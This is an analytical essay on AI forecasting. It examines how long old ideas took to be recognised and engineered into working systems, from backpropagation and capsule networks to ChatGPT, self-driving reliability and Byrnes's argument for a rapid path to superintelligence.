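In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) adds that the type of computer matters as well as its speed. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one at a time, while neural networks mostly need large matrix multiplications, which can be done in parallel. Researchers had called for parallel machines in the early 1980s, but special chips for neural networks found no mass market, and several parallel computers of the time suited logic programs better. Graphics chips, developed with money from video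 game players, happened to do the parallel calculations that neural networks needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Sutton and Hooker both emphasise hardware, but their accounts have opposite consequences for forecasting. If ideas succeed once computation is cheap enough, as Sutton's account suggests, a forecaster can estimate when by extending the price trend. That trend isn't enough if success depends, as in Hooker's account, on a suitable kind of chip that someone happened to develop for another purpose. Hooker also worries that chips designed for current methods make it more expensive to try others. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a possible example, text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage step by step instead of writing it from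 left to right.

A lack of computing power can't explain the delay between the perceptron and backpropagation. A network that solves exclusive-or needs only nine adjustable numbers, and a computer of the 1960s could have trained it. The field lacked a unit with a usable slope and someone who knew the engineers' method. This delay is a counterexample to the view, held by some people, that ideas were never the bottleneck. Neither Sutton nor Hooker goes that far.

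Later ideas mattered too. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which had originally taken three days to train, and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. Adding techniques invented since 1989 cut its error rate by about 60%, with the same training images. Google's counting model is a similar case, because its method could make little use of the huge amount of text and computation put into it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to Sutton in 2019 that people had designed the convolutions in image networks to exploit their knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

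The evidence fits a narrower claim, that computation decided *when* several good ideas succeeded. It also helped to decide which ideas people considered good.

### The old ideas that stayed dead

All five ideas in this history succeeded, which is why people looked for their origins. A reader who sees only these cases will overestimate how often an old idea is worth reviving. The literature is also so large that almost any new method will resemble something in it.

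Some revivals have disappointed. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues renewed interest in deep networks by first training each layer without labels, using a type of network from the 1980s. By 2014, according to Schmidhuber's overview, most networks that won contests skipped this step. Capsule networks, Hinton's attempt to make image recognition keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, go back to ideas he published around 1981. He revived them in 2011 and again in 2017, but they have not replaced ordinary image networks. Hooker cites two Google researchers who found that capsule networks run very badly on graphics chips and similar hardware, so they may have failed because of the hardware rather than a flaw in the idea.

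Nobody has counted how many old ideas people have retried at modern scale without success, and failed revivals seldom get published. If five revivals worked out of ten, searching the old literature would be an excellent strategy, but if five worked out of 500, the success rate would be 1%.

In a fair test, researchers would choose old papers at random, before anyone knew which would work, and rebuild each method with current computers. If none of 200 papers produced an improvement, the true success rate would probably be below 1.5%, because at that rate there is only a 5% chance of 200 failures in a row. That result would mean the search takes a lot of work, but it wouldn't refute Carmack, whose claim requires only about six useful ideas. A success rate of 0.06% among 10,000 old papers would supply them.

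The test couldn't rely on small models either, because they can hide the value of an idea like the transformer.

### Dating a breakthrough

If an idea appears several times before it succeeds, its date depends on which appearance a historian counts. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Schmidhuber gives 1970 for the efficient general method and 1981 for its first use specifically in neural networks. Many textbooks start with 1986. Each date is defensible because each marks a different event.

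| Idea | Early statement | Revivals | Success at scale | Years between | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable networks | Perceptron, 1957 | Multilayer training, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 55 | Backpropagation, graphics chips, labelled photographs |
| Backpropagation | Kelley, 1960 | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, 1974; Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 52 | Units with better slopes, graphics chips, data |
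| Self-play | Samuel, 1959 | Temporal-difference learning, 1988; TD-Gammon, 1992 | AlphaZero, 2017 | 58 | Deep networks, better search, thousands of processors |
| Predicting the next symbol | Shannon, 1948 | Bengio's neural model, 2003 | GPT-3, 2020 | 72 | The transformer, text from the internet, computation |
| Attention | Fast weights, 1991 | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Transformer, 2017 | 26 | A practical use in translation, parallel chips |

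Several of the changes in the last column are themselves ideas from the table. AlexNet needed backpropagation, and GPT-3 needed both backpropagation and attention. A fully described idea might therefore not succeed until another idea was available. Most of these ideas succeeded when the last of several things they needed became available.

The choice of starting date also affects forecasts, and Lindy's law doesn't determine which one to use. Alexander used the law to get a median wait of nine years, counting from the transformer in 2017. Counting from Bahdanau's paper makes the wait 12 years, and starting with Schmidhuber's fast weights makes it 35.

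If AGI needs one more idea, the date that idea is published may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Someone who read about fast weights in 1991 would have seen the core idea of attention, but could not have known that demonstrating its value would take work on machine translation, a new kind of chip and 26 years.

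## Advances that were not recognised at first

Schmidhuber's fast weights appeared about 26 years before the transformer, and several people had to reinvent backpropagation before most of the field noticed it. The time between an idea's first appearance and most people seeing its importance is its recognition lag. This matters to forecasters because the idea that AGI needs, if it needs one, may already exist. That could happen in four ways:

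- Almost nobody reads the work.
- Specialists read it but think it's unimportant.
- A small group sees its value, while the rest of the field doesn't hear about it or doesn't believe it.
- The people who have the idea keep it secret.

### Sleeping beauties

Some scientific papers, known as "sleeping beauties", attract almost no citations for years and then suddenly become popular. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) introduced the name and made the first large count of them. Van Raan looked for papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years and then more than 20 over the next four. Among about a million papers from 1988, he found 48. Allowing up to two citations a year in the first ten years added another 311.

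His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans, which nobody else cited for about a decade. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. (The paper's citation count is no longer a clean measure of its influence on physics. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) points out that papers about sleeping beauties now cite it as an example.)

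Van Raan had to choose his cut-offs arbitrarily. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this by giving every paper a "beauty coefficient". Draw a straight line from the number of citations a paper received in its first year to the number in its best year, *t*ₘ. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line, the coefficient is

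*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* = 0 to *t*ₘ.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10, its peak. The line rises by 2 citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a *B* of 90. If the paper had received 5 citations a year in years 1 to 9, the gaps would add up to 45, and *B* would be 9 because the formula divides each gap by that year's citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily along the line has a *B* of 0.

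Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers and found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. They concluded that delayed recognition isn't exceptional, whereas van Raan found only a few dozen cases in a million. Most of the difference comes from how many citations a paper needs when it awakens to count as a sleeping beauty. A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then 8 in its best year has a *B* of 36, which puts it in Ke's top 1%, where the cutoff is 33.

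Some awakenings may be luck, as Burrell (2005) suggested in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, but luck doesn't easily explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping their order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas the real scores went above 1,700. Among the thousand highest-scoring papers in all fields, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so researchers outside a paper's intended audience are often the ones who recognise its ideas.

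In *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017) examined 178,383 computer science papers with at least 20 citations. They found 5,086 "sleeping beauties" (2.85%), papers whose yearly citations stayed below a fifth of their eventual peak for ten years. About 13% of these were in artificial intelligence and another 5% in machine learning. The data end in 2011, before AlexNet.

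Dey and colleagues also trained a program to identify sleeping beauties early. At its first test date, it flagged 45% of the sleeping beauties, and 73% of its flags were correct. But sleeping beauties made up half of the test papers, compared with a true share of 2.85%. At that share and with the same error rates, only about 7% of its flags would be correct, and even that would require knowing in advance which papers will reach 20 citations.

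### Papers that conferences turned down

A low citation count doesn't show whether people dismissed a paper or never read it. A conference rejection is more informative, because the reviewers were at least given the paper to read.

In January 2013, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described the method now known as word2vec. The method learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours, and arithmetic on these lists captures some meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". ICLR, a machine learning conference then in its first year, rejected the paper, according to Mikolov's account on the website of CIIRC, the Czech institute where he works. Mikolov and colleagues presented it at the conference as a workshop poster instead.

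The reviewers could see the results, but the method may have looked like a step backwards. It was essentially Bengio's 2003 neural language model with the hidden layer removed. Removing that layer made it fast enough to train on more than a billion words in a day, and this speed mattered more than sophistication. The rejection delayed recognition only briefly. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, accepted a follow-up paper the same year and gave it an award a decade later, by which time it had more than 40,000 citations, according to NeurIPS (2023).

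In 2014 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean submitted a paper to NeurIPS on distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from all the probabilities the large one assigns, so it can learn, for instance, that a particular handwritten 3 looks a little like an 8. On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with 67 for the large network. NeurIPS rejected the paper, and Dean has recalled that reviewers doubted it would have much impact. They had some reason for doubt, since researchers at Cornell had compressed models in a similar way in 2006 and digits are an easy test. Companies now routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their best models.

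Reviewers at that same conference were poor at predicting impact in general. Its two programme chairs later compared review scores with citations, and *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire* reports little relation between the two among roughly 400 accepted papers. This is partly because the accepted papers' scores were all fairly high and so varied little. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores were cited more, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than important ones.

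Accepted papers can also go unrecognised. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston presented a single neural network that handled several language tasks. Both later worked at Facebook. Facebook (2018) says the ideas took several years to become mainstream because they were so different from what language researchers were doing.

### Baidu's scaling curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published one of the most useful findings in modern AI more than two years before OpenAI's well-known paper on scaling laws. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained models for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas the error followed a power law,

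error ∝ *m*^(−β),

where *m* is the amount of training data and β ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. At the low end, ten times as much data reduces the error by 15%. At the high end, it reduces it by 55%.

Hestness and colleagues published the curves openly and wrote that they had significant implications for research and practice. Specialists read the paper, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) calls it the most relevant earlier work. But OpenAI's paper in January 2020 got far more attention. It dealt with transformers and gave companies a way to plan a training budget, and GPT-3 followed four months later. In 2017 nobody had seen a language model gain new abilities just because its error had fallen, so it was easy to regard a smooth error curve as only an engineering result.

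A few people noticed early that models improve steadily with scale. Dario Amodei has said he saw this while working on speech recognition at Baidu around 2015, and he later helped write the OpenAI paper. By 2023 the practical value of this pattern was clear. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and from it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error soon after training began.

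### Step-by-step prompting

GPT-3 was bad at multiplication when OpenAI released it in 2020. That July, early users and players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on the model, found that it did much better if they wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The writer Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the technique widely and that several academic groups later rediscovered it.

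Most of the field learned of the technique from a Google paper in January 2022, which called it chain-of-thought prompting. In the paper's published version, worked steps in the prompt raised a large Google model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. The players knew the same basic trick eighteen months earlier, but their only evidence was game transcripts, with no systematic measurements. Researchers who didn't spend time on those forums were unlikely to see it, and those who did could reasonably suspect players of sharing only their best results.

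Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the Google paper came 19 months after GPT-3's, so for all that time a public model had been much more capable than people thought. A forecaster who relied on GPT-3's official arithmetic scores would have underestimated what the model could already do.

### The rumour about Q*

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. The project, called Q*, could supposedly solve some primary school mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told another outlet that the board never received one. Altman, who had since been reinstated, called the report an "unfortunate leak" but did not explain the project.

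Outsiders had good reasons to discount the report about Q*. The ability it described was unimpressive, nobody could check it, and the story surfaced during a corporate crisis. Yann LeCun told people to ignore the speculation and guessed that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at planning, which he said nearly every leading laboratory was working on. There had also been a public clue in May 2023, when OpenAI published research on rewarding a model for each correct step in a solution. The method solved 78% of the problems in a sample from a mathematics benchmark.

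In July 2024 Reuters linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, and on 12 September OpenAI released the result as o1. OpenAI hasn't published a full history of the method, so the connection rests mainly on press reports. If they're right, people inside the company knew about an important advance more than nine months before anyone outside could test it. This secrecy has continued, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced mathematical results from a model it had not yet released.

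### Capsule networks

Other ideas got plenty of attention early and then did not produce the expected results, so these cases alone are not a reason to take every neglected or rumoured idea seriously.

Few proposed advances had better credentials than capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues at Google revived in October 2017. Ordinary image networks often discard exact positions as they combine features, so they can detect two eyes and a mouth without checking that these form a face. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a list of numbers. The list can be treated as an arrow whose length represents the probability that an object or part is present and whose direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule for a part predicts the state of the whole object. If the predictions from several parts agree, the network strengthens their connections to that object's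 capsule, a process called routing by agreement.

In early tests, a small capsule network misread only 0.25% of handwritten digits. On pairs of overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.0%, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary network. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, when the best ordinary networks were already below 4%. The paper compared this result with the first results from ordinary networks on the same photographs, which was fair for a young method and made the weak result look like a starting point.

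Evidence against capsule networks built up gradually, with no single experiment refuting them. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues tested several routing methods and found that they often did no better than connecting the capsules uniformly or at random. In 2021 another group compared capsule networks with ordinary ones and found that they weren't more robust to distorted images, though this had been one of their main supposed advantages. Unsuitable hardware may also have held capsule networks back.

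### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, rose and fell much more quickly. Sapient published it in June 2025 and claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 tasks. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow "planner" network and a fast "worker" network take turns. Posts about HRM on X attracted more than 4 million views.

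ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested these claims in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that aren't available online, which was impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time while keeping the rest the same. If the score hardly changes, that part wasn't responsible for it.

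| Part changed | Result on public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Planner and worker replaced with an ordinary transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refining the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the refinement loop instead of one | About double the score |
| 560 additional training tasks removed | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost the same score |

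A transformer came close to HRM's score even though ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings and HRM used more computation. HRM's advertised design therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back into it for another attempt, which the original paper had described only briefly. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one in the test scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one.

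HRM was also less general than its score suggested. It trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the puzzles' answers, and identified each puzzle by a code number. It couldn't be used on a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

HRM's loop of repeated refinement did prove useful. The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won the ARC Prize award for the best paper of 2025, kept the loop, replaced the two networks with one, and reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of that score came from running the model on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. HRM's split between planner and worker was not the advance it first seemed to be, but people who dismissed the whole paper would have missed a useful technique.

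### Why the early evidence looks the same

Word2vec, distillation, capsule networks and HRM all began with good results on fairly small tests. An invented example shows why we can't tell from such results which ideas will matter. Suppose three methods have errors that follow power laws, like the curves found at Baidu, and let *C* be the amount of computation relative to that used in a first small experiment.

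| Method | Error formula | *C* = 1 | *C* = 10 | *C* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | 10 × *C*^(−0.05) | 10.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Decisive idea | 11 × *C*^(−0.07) | 11.0 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Dead end | 9 × *C*^(−0.03) | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.9 |

In the small experiment, the dead end performs best and the decisive idea performs worst. The decisive idea doesn't overtake the established method until *C* is about 120. Researchers could spot the decisive idea earlier by comparing how fast the errors fall, but between *C* = 1 and *C* = 10 its error falls by 15%, compared with 11% for the established method. Random variation between training runs, or better tuning of one method, could easily hide a difference that small.

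Decisive ideas are also rare, so even a reliable test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is decisive, and a small experiment gives promising results for 80% of decisive ideas and 10% of the others. After one promising result, the chance that the idea is decisive is only 0.8%. Each further independent success multiplies the odds by eight, so it takes four successes in total to reach about 80%. Four tests at the same small scale wouldn't be independent, because they would all miss any weakness that appears only at a larger scale.

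An ablation can show which part of a system produced a result, as ARC Prize's ablation of HRM did, but not whether the result will hold at a thousand times the scale. HRM's claims were quick to check because the code was public and the main test cost $148.50.

### Whether a crowded field would notice

A natural objection is that someone would spot a good idea at once, because AI now has so many researchers and so much money, companies compete fiercely, and a better method would be worth billions. This is also the usual reply to Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group discovers a far more powerful kind of AI before others take it seriously.

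Good evidence supports the objection. Four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published a method that produced similar abilities. Word2vec and step-by-step prompting took months or a year and a half to be recognised, while the ideas of the 1950s and 1960s took decades. The objection is probably right for ideas that anyone can test cheaply and that help immediately.

Having more competitors helps less with recognising ideas that pay off only in a very large training run, because it doesn't make such a run cheaper. A bigger field also doesn't give each paper more attention. NeurIPS received 13,330 submissions in 2023 and had 968 area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee decisions, or about 14 submissions per chair. The field's attention also goes to whatever is already popular, as the millions of views for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) showed.

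Recent lags also look short partly because ideas that take longer to recognise aren't on the list yet. As of 2026, the longest lag we can observe for an idea published in 2017 is nine years. If a paper from 2019 turns out in 2040 to have contained what was needed for AGI, a list of neglected ideas made in 2026 would leave it out.

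## From a key idea to a working system

If a paper from 2019 does contain the idea that AGI needs, someone still has to turn it into a system. The time between a key idea and a system that puts it to full use is its engineering lag. It can include five kinds of work:

- making the idea work at all, usually in a small experiment;
- gathering the data the system learns from;
- building hardware that can run it;
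- scaling up, which means training bigger versions with more data and computation;
- reaching reliability, so that people can depend on the system without checking everything it does.

Engineers can do some of this work at the same time, so the lag is often shorter than the steps' combined time. Suppose the first experiment takes one year. Gathering data then takes two years, while building hardware takes three. Scaling up needs both and takes another year, and making the system reliable takes two more. The lag is 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7 years, although the work adds up to nine. Having the data in advance would save no time, because scaling up would still have to wait for the hardware. If the data and the hardware both existed already, the lag would fall to four years.

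### From the transformer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five years and five months after Google researchers published the transformer paper in June 2017. The idea worked from the start, but only for translation and one other language task. The largest transformer in the paper had 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

OpenAI spent the first year making the transformer more general. In June 2018, it released its first GPT model, which it had trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. After some further training on each task, the model beat the best previous results on 9 of the 12 language tasks OpenAI tried.

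Scaling up took the next two years. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, roughly 14,000 times as many as the largest transformer of 2017. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes for training, and Microsoft built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips.

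GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but bad at doing what people asked. When told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. OpenAI fixed much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers the model had produced. OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that this network scored highly. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then applied the method to conversation in ChatGPT.

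| Interval | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to June 2018 | 12 months | Turning a translation system into a general language model |
| June 2018 to May 2020 | 23 months | Scaling up, with more text and more chips |
| May 2020 to November 2022 | 30 months | Training models to follow instructions and hold a conversation |

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had described the feedback method well before 2022. They posted their paper on learning from human comparisons on 12 June 2017, the same day the transformer paper appeared online. They used the method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. It could not have produced ChatGPT then, because no language model was good enough for people's rankings to be of much use.

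### Old algorithms and new datasets

The transformer's lag was short by the standards of earlier AI. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were when each of six well-known milestones happened.

| Milestone | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
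| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | 18 years | 2.7 years |

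Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for the next breakthroughs might already be in the literature, lacking only the right dataset. If so, a company could greatly shorten the engineering lag by paying for data.

Six cases are too few to establish this, and he chose them from the most publicised advances, which leaves out algorithms that got good data and still failed. Some of the entries are also debatable. Deep Blue relied heavily on special chips that searched about 200 million positions a second, so a lack of grandmaster games was probably not what had held it back. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games, and the program generated its own experience by playing them.

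The gap between the two averages could also arise even if data didn't matter. People keep replacing old datasets with larger ones, so a new system normally uses a recent one. If a better dataset came out every five years, the newest would be two and a half years old on average, which is close to Wissner-Gross's figure. The algorithms look old partly because he dated them from their first version, although five of the six systems used a variant.

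He also speculated that existing algorithms might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right data. Language models had passed such exams by 2023, but they used the transformer, which was published after he wrote.

### Self-driving cars

In self-driving cars, reliability has taken the longest to achieve. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work, described the history to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that could drive itself on roads. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

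Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that succeeds 99% has two, and so on. He thinks each extra nine takes about the same amount of work, although it removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. At Tesla, his team got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Suppose a demonstration car completes 90% of its ten-mile trips without a serious mistake, so it makes one about every 100 miles. Patel put the human rate at one every 400,000 miles. Closing this 4,000-fold gap takes 3.6 more nines of reliability (log₁₀ 4,000), or six to nine years at Tesla's pace. Passengers would have no reason to suspect this gap, since nine trips out of ten would go without a serious mistake.

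Karpathy's rule is an impression from one company, and at least one part of the work grows much faster than the rule suggests. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes a mistake less than once in *N* miles, a company needs about 3*N* miles of driving without a mistake, because a car that averages one mistake every *N* miles would have an exp(−3), or 5%, chance of driving that far without one. Each extra nine therefore takes ten times as much driving to confirm. A company can keep up only if it expands its fleet or tests in simulation.

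Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By Waymo's own figures, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026.

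Waymo's cars still need a lot of remote help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, based on data from California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo has about six nines of reliability measured by miles without an injury crash, but only two measured by miles without a call for help. These calls may prevent crashes, but human drivers don't need remote assistance.

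Rare situations remain the hardest for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), so at least one attempted fix had not solved the problem.

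### Karpathy's ten years

Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, good enough to employ in place of a person. He said agents still needed to become more intelligent, use computers properly, handle more than text, and remember what people taught them. When Patel asked why this would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said that he had spent about 15 years watching AI predictions succeed and fail, and that the problems felt solvable but difficult. He based his estimate on experience and intuition, not a calculation.

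Patel doubted that self-driving cars were a good guide to other AI. Much of the early work on them went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply. Automating a new kind of office work might therefore be more like introducing a working self-driving car to a new city. Copying a program also costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but was unsure how much common sense language models give developers. He expected important software to need to be as reliable as self-driving cars, since one mistake can expose millions of people's private data.

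Within three months he had changed his mind about part of this. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving 80% of it to agents in December. By October 2026 he was saying that the most advanced agents could finish in weeks what had taken leading experts years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

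These statements give no new date for AGI, and they are compatible with the march of nines. Karpathy still checked the agents' code closely and warned that the agents made subtle conceptual mistakes. A programmer can get a lot of work out of an agent that fails one time in ten if she can catch the failures, but a passenger asleep in a self-driving car can't catch the car's mistakes. The last part of the engineering lag therefore matters much less for an AI that assists researchers than for one that replaces a doctor or a driver, and AI may speed up research long before anyone trusts it to work alone.

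### Why the next lag might be short

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that companies spent most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could immediately give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

The timeline above supports only part of this. Scaling was the main work for 23 of the 65 months, or for 35 if one includes the first year, when OpenAI was still finding out what to scale. OpenAI spent most of the remaining months teaching the model to be useful. Some of that time was unnecessary, because OpenAI had both GPT-3 and the basic feedback method by mid-2020, and a company that knew how popular a chatbot would be could have built one sooner. Alexander is also right about the cost of experiments. Renting enough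 chips to repeat GPT-3's training run cost a few hundred thousand dollars by 2025, so the first serious test of a new method could cost less than many companies spend on one researcher.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes much further. In 2025 he argued that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field, in two years at most. He relies on four premises:

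1. Language models will never become AGI, but some other learning method can, because the human brain has one.
2. That method is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a similar structure throughout, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.
3. It needs very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run a system at human level.
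4. Nearly all the difficulty comes before the method does anything impressive.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Language models start by imitating human writing, so they became impressive early, and Byrnes expects them to struggle to go much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess, and would look useless for a long time. But a method that could reach human level without copying people would surpass it with more training. Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research, and he thinks it might even happen within a single training run.

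His two-year period starts when the method still seems irrelevant, which may be long after someone first publishes the idea. The full engineering lag could therefore be decades, and almost all of it could pass before anyone outside a small group pays attention.

### Whether someone would have found it already

Critics of Byrnes usually object that if a far better method existed, someone would already have found it, because it would be worth a fortune. He accepts that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they become possible, but points out that it does happen. Suitcases, for example, went without wheels for decades. He also suggests that the Riemann hypothesis, still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, might have an elegant proof.

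A better version of the objection is that before anyone has a complete version of a powerful new method, someone should have an incomplete one that is already good enough to sell. Investors would then fund it heavily, and progress would be fast but visible over several years. This is Christiano's general argument for smooth progress. Byrnes replies that language models are already so capable that nobody would buy an incomplete version until it could do something they can't. By then, if his fourth premise is true, little work would remain.

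The disagreement depends on whether a half-finished version of the method would be useful. Byrnes challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would keep such a system from superintelligence for years without stopping it from doing impressive work. Reliability is an obvious candidate, given the record of self-driving cars. He would answer that his hypothetical system, unlike those cars, could learn a new situation the way a person does, and that people learn to drive without years of engineering for each kind of construction zone.

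His third premise is easier to doubt. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each were one parameter stored in one byte, they would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. Byrnes thinks the brain's useful calculations need much less memory than this, but nobody knows how to test that yet. Even if he is wrong, the lag may not be much longer, because leading companies have data centres full of chips.

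### Why it might be long

Critics who expect a long lag point to data, integration and unsolved sub-problems.

To build an AI that can run a restaurant with current methods, developers might collect emails and records from hundreds of successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Either could take years, and much of what an owner knows has never been written down. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would skip these steps and learn the job as a new owner does. But this assumes the new method works as well as he hopes, and a less complete one might need new data for every occupation.

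Integration means getting a method to work with everything around it. A company that switched from transformers might have to rewrite the software that divides training among thousands of chips. Its chips might also suit the new method poorly, which is Hooker's worry. Waymo needed sensors, maps, remote staff and permits as well as a program that could drive.

Sub-problems that engineers may not know about can cause the longest delays. At OpenAI in the mid-2010s, Karpathy worked on an agent that would use a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It learned by trial and error, but made little progress because random clicking almost never earned a reward. He now says the project was far too early. It needed a language model to start from, and a good enough one didn't exist for years. More money in 2016 would only have paid for more trial and error. Companies now build such agents on top of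 language models.

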